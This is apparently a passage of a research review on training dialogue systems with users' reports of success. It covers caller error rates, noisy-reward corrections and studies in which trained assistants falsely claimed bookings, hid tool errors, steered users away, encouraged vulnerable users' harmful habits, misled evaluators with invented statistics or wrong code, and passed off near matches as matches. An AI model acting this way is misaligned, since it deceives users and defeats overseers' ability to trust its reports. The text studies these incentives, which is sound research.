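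These are net figures, so they understate the number of individual disagreements. The inferred goal is sometimes the stricter standard. In the laboratory, callers using one version of the system met the assigned goal in 46.7% of calls and the inferred goal in only 42.0%. This can happen if a caller asks for something that isn't on the sheet and the system fails to supply it. Jurčíček and colleagues describe the assigned-goal scores as significantly lower than the inferred-goal scores, but that is true only of their Mechanical Turk trial.

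### Callers who miss a failure or don't mind it

Jurčíček and colleagues inspected 30 of the rated dialogues to check whether callers' reports were accurate. Every dialogue that a caller had rated as a failure was a failure, but many of those rated as successes should have been rated as failures too. The researchers concluded that callers are too optimistic and report failure only if something has gone seriously wrong. They don't say how many of the 30 ratings were wrong, or whether a second person checked their judgement.

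Carelessness is an obvious explanation. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid $0.20 per call and were unsupervised. To submit feedback, they had to enter a code that the system gave out at the end of the call. The code proved that they had called, but not that they had been attentive. Someone who always answers "yes" to get through the form falsely reports success on every incomplete call, and a few such people can distort the results if they call often. Three workers made more than 40 calls each, while half made fewer than three.

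If careless answers were the main cause of the gap between perceived and objective success, the gap should have been smaller among the laboratory callers, who earned four times as much per call and had a supervisor in the room. But it was about the same when objective success was measured against the inferred goal. The comparison rests on only 17 people in Cambridge, so carelessness could still have a moderate effect.

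Callers may also knowingly accept a near match. Whether that makes their report of success wrong depends on how near the match is and what the caller needs, so an outsider has to choose a cutoff. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues counted a call to a Pittsburgh telephone service for bus times as successful if the system gave a stop within 15 minutes' walk of the requested one, a time within an hour of the requested time, or a different bus serving the same route.

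One of their test scenarios asks for a bus that reaches the airport by 10:45 in the morning. Under the one-hour rule, a bus arriving at 11:30 would be acceptable. A tester with no plane to catch might accept it too, but a traveller with a flight at noon would not. In a case like this, the traveller's judgment is better than the rule or the tester's opinion, because only the traveller knows how much arriving 45 minutes late matters.

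Correct but unhelpful answers raise the same difficulty. Black and colleagues ask how to score a plain "No" when a caller wants to know whether a bus runs from where he is to the airport. The answer may be true, but it would help him more to hear that a direct bus stops two blocks away. They suggest that success might have to be a matter of degree, but they don't propose a way to measure it.

### Answers that callers can't check

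In the cases so far, callers could have noticed the problem by looking at the sheet again or thinking about whether a later bus would do. But when the system gives false information, they often have nothing to compare it with.

The Pittsburgh challenge shows how common such answers can be. The organisers first tested the competing systems on speech researchers, most of whom knew little about the city's geography, using invented tasks. They then connected three of the systems to the bus company's phone line in the evenings and at night, and scored the logs by hand. The table's two rows of wrong answers are calculated from the organisers' published percentages.

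| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result, researchers with set tasks | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Correct result, live callers | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Live callers wrongly told that there was no bus or no coverage | 13.9% | 17.9% | 11.0% |
| Live callers given a wrong schedule | 7.3% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Live callers given no answer | 18.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% |

Between 17% and 21% of live callers who spoke to a system received a wrong answer. Some would have noticed the error, for example because the system repeated the wrong street name. But a caller who hears only that no bus runs at that time has little reason to doubt it. The published results don't include callers' own reports, so we can't tell how many of these callers thought the call had succeeded.

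Language models can make such errors harder to notice because they answer fluently even about things that aren't in the database. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked 20 employees of a technology company to find and book restaurants and hotels by texting with a language model. The model was trained on MultiWOZ, the collection of human conversations used in the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge. Half the participants received ordinary MultiWOZ goals. The others received goals that also included one or two realistic requests the system couldn't handle, such as finding a place that allows dogs.

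One participant with an extended goal asked whether a restaurant had seats for wheelchair users. The system had no information about wheelchair access, but it said yes and offered to book a table, and the participant accepted. Kim and colleagues call this "pretending". They found it in 23.6% of turns with the extended goals, compared with 2.4% with the ordinary ones.

After each conversation, participants said whether they had achieved the goal and whether anything had bothered them. Only 4 of the 49 conversations with extended goals ended without a complaint, compared with 24 of the 50 with ordinary goals. Participants complained about repetition and irrelevant replies, but Kim and colleagues report that they did not identify the pretended answers as a problem.

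This is good evidence that people can overlook invented answers, but it doesn't show how often they report success falsely. The feedback form had boxes for repeated, unrelated, contradictory and awkward replies but none for false ones, so a participant who suspected a false answer would have had to write it in a separate text field. Kim and colleagues also cite participants' comments as a sign of pretended answers, so a few people may have been suspicious.

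Checking against a recorded goal might also miss the wheelchair error. In MultiWOZ, recorded goals contain only what the database covers. If the table was booked for the right time, the database check would pass and the participant would report success, but both verdicts would be wrong. The agreement filter would keep this conversation as a reliable example. Examining only the conversations where the verdicts differ therefore misses some of the errors that matter most to a user.

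### Reports of failure after a complete call

Callers sometimes report failure even though the system delivered everything on their task sheet. Gašić and colleagues attribute this to erratic behaviour by the system. For example, a caller might get the right pub, address and phone number but still report failure because the system asked twice about French food.

Even with the random policy, four in five callers reported success after a complete call, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that callers tend to rate such calls as unsuccessful. The remaining fifth, who reported failure, account for only about four calls. If the true rate of reported failure had been 6%, as with the trained policies, four or more such reports would have occurred about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

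An experiment with a speech-controlled living room offers some indirect support. In *Communication Failures in the Speech-Based Control of Smart Home Systems*, Oulasvirta, Engelbrecht and colleagues had 24 people operate lamps, blinds, a television and other devices by talking to a German-language system called INSPIRE. A researcher typed in what each person said, so speech recognition errors played no part. Participants completed 99.2% of their tasks, yet 26% of exchanges contained at least one error, such as a command that used a word the system didn't know. About half of these errors left the person no closer to finishing the task.

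The same participants rated the system after each set of tasks. *The Relationship of User Errors to Perceived Usability* (Oulasvirta, Möller and colleagues, 2006) presents preliminary results on how the errors relate to those ratings. According to the companion paper, the number of errors correlated with the ratings of quality. Nearly every task succeeded, so failed tasks can't account for much of that relationship. A difficult conversation seems to lower people's opinion of a system even if they get what they asked for.

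However, users were rating quality, not reporting whether the task was done. Someone who has struggled to turn on a lamp can see that it is on, but a caller who gets a phone number after a confusing exchange has no such proof and may reasonably wonder whether it belongs to the right pub. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for information services than for a smart home, but the INSPIRE results don't test it for those services.

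Callers can also report failure because they misremember the task. Suppose the task is to find a cheap pub and get its address, but the caller thinks he also needs the postcode. If he never asks for the postcode, the system isn't at fault for leaving it out, and the recorded goal is the better measure of success. If he does ask and the system doesn't respond to the request, his complaint is fair, even though the system met the recorded goal.

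The inspection of 30 dialogues found no mistaken reports of failure, but the sample was too small to rule them out. Callers in those trials reported failure in a little over a third of calls, so perhaps 10 of the 30 were reported failures. In the 2011 trial, about 14% of reported failures followed complete calls. At that rate, a sample of 10 reported failures would contain no such case about 22% of the time.

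### People with a real need

Almost all of this evidence comes from people doing assigned tasks for money or as a favour to researchers. Su and colleagues wanted their system to learn from real users, but they tested it on Mechanical Turk workers because they had no public service that would attract anyone else. The Pittsburgh bus information line had real callers, and several groups used it to compare them with recruited ones.

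In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) had 39 recruits call from a laboratory with three tasks each, and compared 102 of their calls with 200 from the public. The recruits completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%. The recruits used more words per turn and took more turns per call, while the public interrupted more and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues take this as a sign that recruits are more patient and try harder to finish.

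The completion rates are weak evidence that callers got correct information, because a call counted as complete if the system looked something up and told the caller the result. If the system misheard the stop and read out the wrong bus, the call still counted as complete. Ai and colleagues didn't collect success reports from either group, so their comparison shows that real callers behave differently but not whether they judge success more accurately.

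Forgotten task details and near matches accepted out of indifference should cause fewer disagreements between perceived and objective success outside the laboratory. A person who needs a bus has no task sheet to misread and is unlikely to forget where he is going. He can judge whether a near match is good enough, and if he lives in Pittsburgh he may recognise an implausible route. If evaluators can reconstruct what he wanted, the record of his goal is also less likely to include requirements he never had.

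Callers with a real need still can't see the timetable, so they can't check the system's answer against it. Wrong answers that sound right would therefore probably make up a larger share of the remaining disagreements. A disputed success report would then be more likely to be the caller's mistake if it came from a real caller than if it came from a Mechanical Turk worker. This is an inference from the causes of disagreement, since none of these studies has both perceived and objective success ratings for real callers.

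Real callers can discover the error later, but usually only after they have answered the question at the end of the call. Someone given a wrong departure time finds out at the bus stop. The participant with the wheelchair question would have found out at the restaurant door if the need had been real. By then, both would have reported success, and a learning system would already have used their reports as rewards.

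Users never discover some errors. A user who is wrongly told there is no bus may take a taxi and go on believing it, so he would give the same false report if asked again the next day.

An objective measure can also record a failure that isn't evidence of a bad system. Black and colleagues counted every call that ended without an answer as a failure, but they note that some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived and they no longer needed the information.

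### Checking what happened afterwards

To find out which verdict is usually wrong, researchers would need to examine disputed calls one by one and find out what happened afterwards. A bus information line would suit this because callers have real needs, the outcome is known within hours, and the answers can be checked against the timetable. The system would ask each caller at the end whether the call had succeeded. Two people who didn't know the caller's verdict would then listen to the recording and decide separately what the caller had asked for and whether the answer was right. They would need the recording because a log contains only the speech recogniser's version of what the caller said.

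Researchers would contact the caller a day later to ask what he had wanted, whether he had acted on the answer, and whether it had turned out to be correct. Annotators can't tell what he wanted if he never mentioned it. Checking the answer against the timetable would catch errors that the caller still hasn't noticed. The researchers would also have to distinguish wrong answers from problems the system didn't cause. If a caller missed his connection because the bus ran late, the call was still successful, even if he disagrees the next day.

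The sample should include calls on which both verdicts agree, or it would miss cases like the wheelchair booking. It should also be fairly large. At the rates of the 2011 trial, 1,000 calls would contain about 260 false success reports, enough to estimate to within about 6 percentage points the share in which the caller was mistaken. They would contain only about 30 false failure reports, for which the margin would be about 18 points. Many real callers would hang up before giving a verdict or decline the follow-up, and those who had discovered an error might be the most eager to talk. The researchers would therefore have to report how the people they reached differed from the rest.

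## Whether mistaken reports are random or depend on the system's behaviour

A learning system can tolerate many mistaken reports if they occur at random, because over enough calls the policies that complete more tasks still receive more reports of success. Mistaken reports are a bigger problem if their likelihood depends on the system's behaviour, because the system can then earn more reward by changing how often callers are mistaken, without completing any more tasks. An overall error rate does not distinguish random errors (noise) from errors that depend on the system's behaviour (bias).

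### From completion to reported success

Let c be the completion rate, the share of calls that meet the recorded goal. Let t be the chance that a caller reports success after a complete call, and f the same chance after an incomplete one. Complete calls contribute tc to the reported success rate and incomplete calls contribute f(1 − c), so

reported success rate = tc + f(1 − c) = f + (t − f)c

For the policy that learned on-line in the 2011 Cambridge trial, this gives 0.57 + 0.37 × 0.538 = 0.769, which matches the published rate.

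If t and f are the same for every policy and t is larger, the reported rate rises linearly with the completion rate, so a policy that completes more tasks always has a higher reported rate, however lenient the callers are. If t and f are equal, the reports contain no information about completion. If f is larger, policies that complete more tasks have lower reported rates.

The Cambridge reward also includes a cost for each turn, and here even fixed error rates make a difference. With 20 points for a reported success, the average reward is

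20f + 20(t − f)c − average number of turns

The 20f term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores best. But completing a task now adds 20(t − f) points instead of 20, while each turn still subtracts one point. The table shows this arithmetic for the rates that Gašić and colleagues published.

| | t − f | Points added by completing the task | Rise in completion needed to justify one more turn |
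|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free reward | 1 | 20 | 5 percentage points |
| Random policy | 0.54 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Policy learned on-line | 0.37 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Policy learned from a simulated user | 0.26 | 5.2 | 19.2 |

Suppose that confirming the caller's request takes one turn, which deducts 1 point, and raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points. With an error-free reward, the higher completion rate adds 2 points on average, so the system should learn to confirm. At the on-line policy's rates it adds only 0.74 points, so the system should learn not to confirm. A designer who knew t and f could fix this by setting the reward for a reported success to 20/0.37, or about 54 points, but estimating t and f requires recorded goals for at least a sample of calls.

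### When random errors are harmless

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) developed a more general correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They assume that each reward has a known, fixed chance of being flipped, whatever situation the learner is in. They replace the observed rewards with two new values, chosen so that the average equals the true reward. At the on-line Cambridge error rates, a reported success would earn 23.2 points and a reported failure −30.8. Complete calls would then average 20 points and incomplete calls 0, which are their true rewards.

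Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, reaches the best policy with these corrected rewards, but it needs more training. Their upper limit on the number of samples is proportional to 1/(t − f)², which is about 7 at the on-line policy's rates and 15 at the simulator-trained policy's.

Random errors can be harmful when training is short. In the Cambridge simulation, 30% wrong rewards did more harm over about 3,000 dialogues than frequent misunderstandings, probably partly because a system can ask again about a word it misheard but gets only one judgement of success per call. That judgement was also very noisy. If the wrong rewards were random flips, complete calls earned on average only 8 points more than incomplete ones, while the rewards for either kind had a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

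Gašić and colleagues remark that, in theory, a system with unlimited training doesn't need accurate rewards, since only the expected reward matters. This is true if the errors average to zero, but callers' errors don't. They reduce the value of completing a task relative to the penalty for each turn, and training on more calls won't correct this.

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with rewards from a verifier, a program that checks each answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same straight-line formula for a verifier's mistakes. They assume that the error rates do not vary with the question or the answer, and that, once we know whether an answer is correct, the verifier's error is independent of the randomness in producing that answer.

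In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar model. They find that wrong answers disappear during training if t − f is positive, with noise mainly affecting how long this takes, but replace correct answers if t − f is negative. Their basic model has no penalty for length, so shrinking the reward doesn't change the best policy, whereas in the Cambridge system it does. In experiments on writing Python programs, with artificial errors added to the reward, training went from improving the model to making it worse as t − f fell below zero.

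Results from actual training are less consistent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Another model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although t − f was still 0.4.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic, holding the total error in the rewards fixed and varying the share that favoured wrong answers. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. This is a concern for training on callers' reports, because false reports of success outnumbered false reports of failure by about 26 to 3 in the on-line trial.

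### The Cambridge rates changed with the policy

All these guarantees hold only if the error rates are fixed, but in the Cambridge trials f rose from 0.26 with the random policy to 0.57 and 0.68 with the two trained ones. Ranking the three policies by the reports still gave the right order, because completion also rose.

Reported success rose by about 49 points from the random policy to the simulator-trained policy, close to the 46-point rise in completion. If t and f had stayed fixed, it would have risen much less, because each one-point rise in completion adds only t − f points to reported success. Some of the rise therefore came from more completed tasks, and some from callers being more likely to report success for the same outcome. The formula can be used to separate the two effects, but their sizes depend on which change is applied first.

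| Order of calculation | Due to completion | Due to changes in t and f |
|---|---|---|
| Completion changes first | 24.8 points | 24.2 points |
| t and f change first | 12.0 points | 37.0 points |

Greater completion therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the rise, depending on the order of the calculation. Neither order is more correct. The results differ because an extra completed task raises the reported success rate less when callers already report success after most incomplete calls.

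Changes of this size are large enough for callers' reports to rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a new policy raised f from 0.57 to 0.68 while t stayed at 0.94. If its completion rate fell from 54% to 34%, callers would report success about as often as before. At any completion rate between those two, the new policy would do worse on the recorded goal but better in the reports.

The rates may also have changed during the on-line trial. Gašić and colleagues found that reported success moved with the objective measures early in training but diverged from them at around dialogue 1,500. If t and f had been constant, the reported rate would have varied linearly with the rate of full completion, apart from chance variation.

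The researchers first checked whether speech recognition could explain what had happened. Word error rates were higher later in the trial, but the later policy handled errors better than the earlier one. They judged this by callers' reports, so a rise in f could account for part of the apparent improvement. Separate values of t and f for each half of the trial would show whether it did, but the researchers don't give them.

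### Why callers became more lenient

Gašić and colleagues think that callers judge more accurately whether a call succeeded when the system behaves irrationally. Once it behaves sensibly, callers find success and failure harder to tell apart and lean towards reporting success.

Some automatic checkers show a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite one that caught 68% of a language model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so the share it missed, f, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A better system's mistakes can therefore be harder to spot, even for a judge that doesn't get impatient or forget the task.

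However, f could also have risen without any change in how callers judge. A random policy often achieves nothing, whereas a trained one is more likely to produce a near miss, such as naming the right pub but leaving out the postcode. To take invented percentages, suppose that under either policy callers report success after 80% of near misses and 10% of calls that achieve nothing. If near misses made up 23% of incomplete calls, f would be 0.26. If they made up 83%, it would be 0.68. A different mix of failures could therefore account for the whole increase.

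Under both explanations, f depends on the policy being learned, but this is a fault only if callers are overlooking more errors, because the system then gets credit it hasn't earned. If more of the failures are near misses, the reports work like partial credit. With the same invented figures and t at 0.94, a policy that completes 60% of calls and achieves nothing in the rest has a reported success rate of 60%, while one that completes 50% and narrowly misses in the rest has a rate of 87%. The first policy does better on the recorded goal, but many callers would sensibly prefer the second.

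The callers in this example make each kind of mistake at a fixed rate, but the ranking still reverses because there are three outcomes instead of two. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the related point that errors with fixed probabilities can change which policy is best when rewards have several levels. Fixed error rates are therefore less likely to preserve the ranking if success is a matter of degree.

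Researchers could separate the two explanations by dividing the incomplete calls into those where the system named a suitable venue and those where it didn't. Within each group, f would rise if callers had become less observant but stay about the same if only the mix of calls had changed. The paper plots partial completion for the on-line trial but doesn't compare it with callers' reports in this way.

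The comparison between policies has other weaknesses. The random policy was used in only 114 calls, about 94 of them incomplete, so the 95% interval for its f runs from roughly 17% to 35%. The whole interval is well below 57%, but it is too wide to justify the decimal places in the decomposition. The two trained policies differ by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. Both the interval and the margin of error treat every call as independent, although many callers made several. The three sets of calls also came from separate trials with slightly different speech recognition, and nobody assigned callers to policies at random. The results therefore show that f was higher with better policies, but they do not establish that better policies caused the increase.

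They also don't show that a system learned to exploit its callers. The policy with the highest f was trained on objective success with a simulated user, so it was never rewarded for a mistaken report. The policy that learned from callers had a lower f, though its average includes the early calls, when it was still close to random. To find exploitation, researchers would have to compare a policy trained on reports with one trained on recorded goals that completes as many tasks, and see whether f is higher for the policy trained on reports.

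### Errors that a system can learn to trigger

Training can reinforce behaviours that attract more mistaken rewards than others, even if those behaviours first appeared by accident. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with language models trained to add and subtract decimals. They started with an exact verifier and introduced one kind of error at a time. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

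Accepting answers that were nearly right had a worse effect. By about step 50 of training, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the model had learned to produce answers that were close enough. Right and wrong answers then earned the same reward, so the model's performance levelled off below what it reached with the exact verifier. A caller who is happy with a nearby restaurant or a slightly later bus similarly rewards near misses.

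In another test, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the problem was not apparent from the initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the initial error rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome. The 26% rate measured with the random Cambridge policy would likewise have been a poor basis for predicting the results of later training.

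Callers are less predictable than these verifiers, which may partly protect a system from learning to exploit their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage. A system might likewise not learn to use a phrase that misleads only an occasional caller.

Errors in ordinary use can also be milder than the ones researchers design. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with weak software tests, which accept too many programs but still distinguish correct programs from wrong ones on average. Wrong programs did not become more common, but close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly in tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance. A good average can therefore hide a few tasks where the system regularly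 earns rewards for mistakes.

Correcting for the average error rates may help even when the rates vary. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model using a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without a correction, training lowered the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. With one of their corrections the score rose to 31.2%, and with the other to 31.9%. However, the verifier's errors depended mostly on format, and its error rate was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, whereas callers mainly err by accepting wrong answers.

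A correction for callers' reports would also go out of date as the policy changed. The values of 23.2 and −30.8 points give incomplete calls an average of 0 only while f is 0.57. If f rose to 0.68, incomplete calls would earn about 6 points each, and the system would again learn from its callers' mistakes. The designer would therefore have to check samples of calls against recorded goals throughout training. Any method has to assume something about the errors. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that any learner can be misled if rewards may be wrong in arbitrary ways.

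## What training on perceived success encourages

A system trained on users' reports can learn to make users report success when the task has failed, even without any plan to deceive them, because a reported success earns the same reward whether or not the system completed the task. We can predict which actions benefit from this by asking what a user would have to check to notice that something was wrong.

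### Behaviours that raise reports but not completion

The simplest behavior that training on perceived success encourages is leaving out a detail. A caller who needs an address but has forgotten to ask for it will report success without it. Giving the address unprompted would not improve this caller's rating and may take an extra turn, for which the Cambridge reward deducts a point.

A system can also present a near match as a match. Suppose a caller asks for a cheap pub that allows children, and the area has none. He may hang up and report failure if the system tells him this, but if it recommends a cheap pub without mentioning children, he may assume the pub meets his request.

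A system can also raise reported success by skipping confirmations that would expose an error. If a traveller asks about Saturday trains and the speech recogniser outputs "Sunday", the question "Do you want to travel on Sunday?" would let him correct the mistake. A system that reads out a departure time straight away saves a turn, and the traveller has no reason to object. Catching the mistake also brings less reward than it should, because many travellers who never learned of it would have reported success anyway.

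False claims about actions the user can't see may earn the highest reward. If a restaurant's booking system is down, an honest reply will probably lead the user to report failure, while "Your table is booked" will probably lead them to report success. The user would give the same report if the booking had really gone through, so the reward favours saying the table is booked whether or not it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about invented references, since readers can't tell whether an answer is really sourced unless they check.

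| Behaviour | What the user would have to check | When he might otherwise find out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a detail | His task sheet, or a list of what he will need later | When he sets out and has no address |
| Presenting a near match as a match | Each of his requirements, against the venue's website or by telephone | On arrival |
| Skipping a confirmation | Which day, place or price the answer was for | At the station |
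| Claiming an unseen action | A confirmation message, or the restaurant's own records | On arrival |

A system will learn one of these behaviours only if it can produce it, tries it often enough in training, and gets better reports as a result. A telephone system from 2011 and a language model differ a good deal in how far they meet these conditions.

### The learning curve of the 2011 system

The 2011 Cambridge trial is the best early test of these predictions because the system learned from callers' reports alone and the researchers could check the same calls against recorded goals. By contrast, ELVIS's reward included a hand-checked recognition score, and the policies trained directly on reports in 2016 have no published completion rates.

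Gašić and colleagues plotted the success rate averaged over the previous 400 calls. Within 680 calls, callers were reporting success about as often as they did with the policy trained on a simulated user. The researchers then let the system keep learning until it had taken 2,960 calls. To their surprise, performance rose and fell over a period of around 1,500 calls instead of levelling off.

The rates of full and partial completion were strongly correlated, but reported success stopped correlating with them around dialogue 1,500. The researchers describe a loss of correlation, which doesn't mean that reported success rose while completion fell, so the curve is not evidence that the system had learned to please callers without completing their tasks.

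Gašić and colleagues found that worse speech recognition later in the trial did not explain the divergence, and attributed it to callers' difficulty in judging a system that behaves sensibly. Chance may also have contributed. The trial contains only about seven separate blocks of 400 calls, and a completion rate measured over one block has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Since both verdicts come from the same calls, chance would tend to move the two curves together, but only weakly, because the correlation between the verdicts on a single call is about 0.44 at the trial's average rates. The researchers' simulations also showed considerable fluctuations in four training runs with error-free rewards.

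The system had little room to mislead callers anyway. It chose among eleven summary actions using four facts about the call: the probabilities of its two best guesses at what the caller wanted, how much of the database matched the best guess, and the type of utterance the caller had just made. It could skip a confirmation or leave out a detail. But it took no bookings, so it couldn't falsely report one, and its actions gave it no obvious way to claim that a pub had a television when it didn't. It also couldn't identify careless callers from those four facts. Even a flawless learning curve would therefore be little evidence about a system that can produce any sentence.

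### A booking assistant that hid its errors

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave a language model a task in which it could claim to have taken an action the user couldn't see. In one conversation, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for his parents' anniversary. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user can't see the tool call or the error. The researchers generated 12,800 such conversation openings for events, flights, hotels and restaurants, and the tool failed in all of them.

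The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The same model, with different instructions, played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, and then repeated the process with the new version.

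Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and after a few rounds it had mostly stopped doing so. Instead, it told users that the booking had succeeded, asked for more information as if it had never tried the tool, or tried to talk them out of booking, for example by asking whether a user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Ratings rose even though no booking ever went through. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

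Williams and colleagues then tried to remove bad conversations from the training data, using another language model as a judge. The judge was given the tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. After this filtering, the assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the judge often failed to flag as harmful. The Cambridge agreement filter has a similar weakness, because it doesn't catch failures that both verdicts miss.

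Another of their experiments shows that a model can learn to treat some users differently. Simulated users described harmful habits, such as gambling. Most gave good ratings only to sensible advice, but a small group, as few as 2% of users in one version, preferred encouragement. The model learned to recognise this group from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while still giving the others sensible advice. In another version, it learned to recognise the group by their favourite colour, which was the only clue.

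If something similar happened with bookings, an assistant might learn to make false claims only to users who seemed unlikely to check. Williams and colleagues didn't test this. This behavior would be hard to detect from an average rate of false success reports, because most users would get honest answers.

The researchers acknowledge two important limits of the booking experiment. The users were simulated, and real booking tools don't always fail. An assistant with a tool that usually works could earn good ratings by making real bookings. It would still gain from lying when the tool failed, because it can see the error and the user can't, but failures would be rarer in training. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can produce this kind of lying, but not how common it would be in practice.

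### Answers that misled paid evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how paid evaluators judged the output of language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two kinds of task. RLHF usually involves training a reward model to predict human judgements and then training a language model to score well on it.

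In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model, based on public comparisons of chatbot replies, and another with one based on human judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. Training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes.

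Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but approval went up.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row corresponds to the share of incomplete calls in Cambridge that callers reported as successful. That share may have risen simply because better policies produced more near misses. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, although the wrong answers could still differ.

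We can also use the first two rows to estimate which answers received the extra approval, because approving a wrong answer raises the evaluators' error rate and approving a right one lowers it. If correctness stayed exactly the same, approved wrong programs increased by about 14 in every 100 programs, and approved right ones didn't increase at all. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 in 100 and approved right answers fell by about 5, so the evaluators were both more lenient and worse at recognising good answers.

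The trained models misled evaluators in several ways. They invented statistics or quoted selectively from the passage, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator ran. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

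Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often. The Cambridge group never published a similar comparison with real callers, in which systems trained on either perceived or objective success are scored on both.

### Objections to that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions no longer came with enough text to determine the answer, so the language model could seldom work it out. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage to check them against. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose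 the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it whatever the question.

They then reran the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they kept the newer model but shortened the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This result did not meet their definition of reward hacking, which required accuracy to fall while the reward rose.

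This is a serious objection to the results on questions about passages, but it doesn't settle whether people were misled. A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing their retrained models' wrong answers were. They also tested only one of the two reward models.

The programming result is less affected. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short during training, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues made only small exploratory checks of this part. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that user feedback has already caused this problem in commercial systems. One of them, Carroll,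 helped lead the booking experiment.

The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the passages were left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't had the full text either. They reply that those judges had other help assessing the arguments. Still, a judge without the passage is much like a caller who can't see the timetable. The original experiment may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary RLHF but a reasonable guide to users who can't check an answer, at least when the system can't find the right answer either.

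That last condition also holds for the booking assistant, whose tool always failed. In both experiments the system had little or no chance of succeeding honestly, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. A better test would let the system choose between helping the user and only making him feel satisfied.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The shopping experiment of Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, comes closer to this. An assistant can see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features, but has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. He questions the assistant, then buys one of the products or none. The outcome has a score for true utility:

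- 0 if he buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet his requirement
- if it does, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price he paid

Liang and colleagues found that training an assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation raised the ratings but lowered utility below zero. An honest assistant can always avoid negative utility by telling the customer which products meet his requirement, or that none do. In one case, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the trained assistant said that two of them did, presenting near matches as matches, as predicted. Ratings and utility also moved in opposite directions when an assistant recommended restaurants or online courses.

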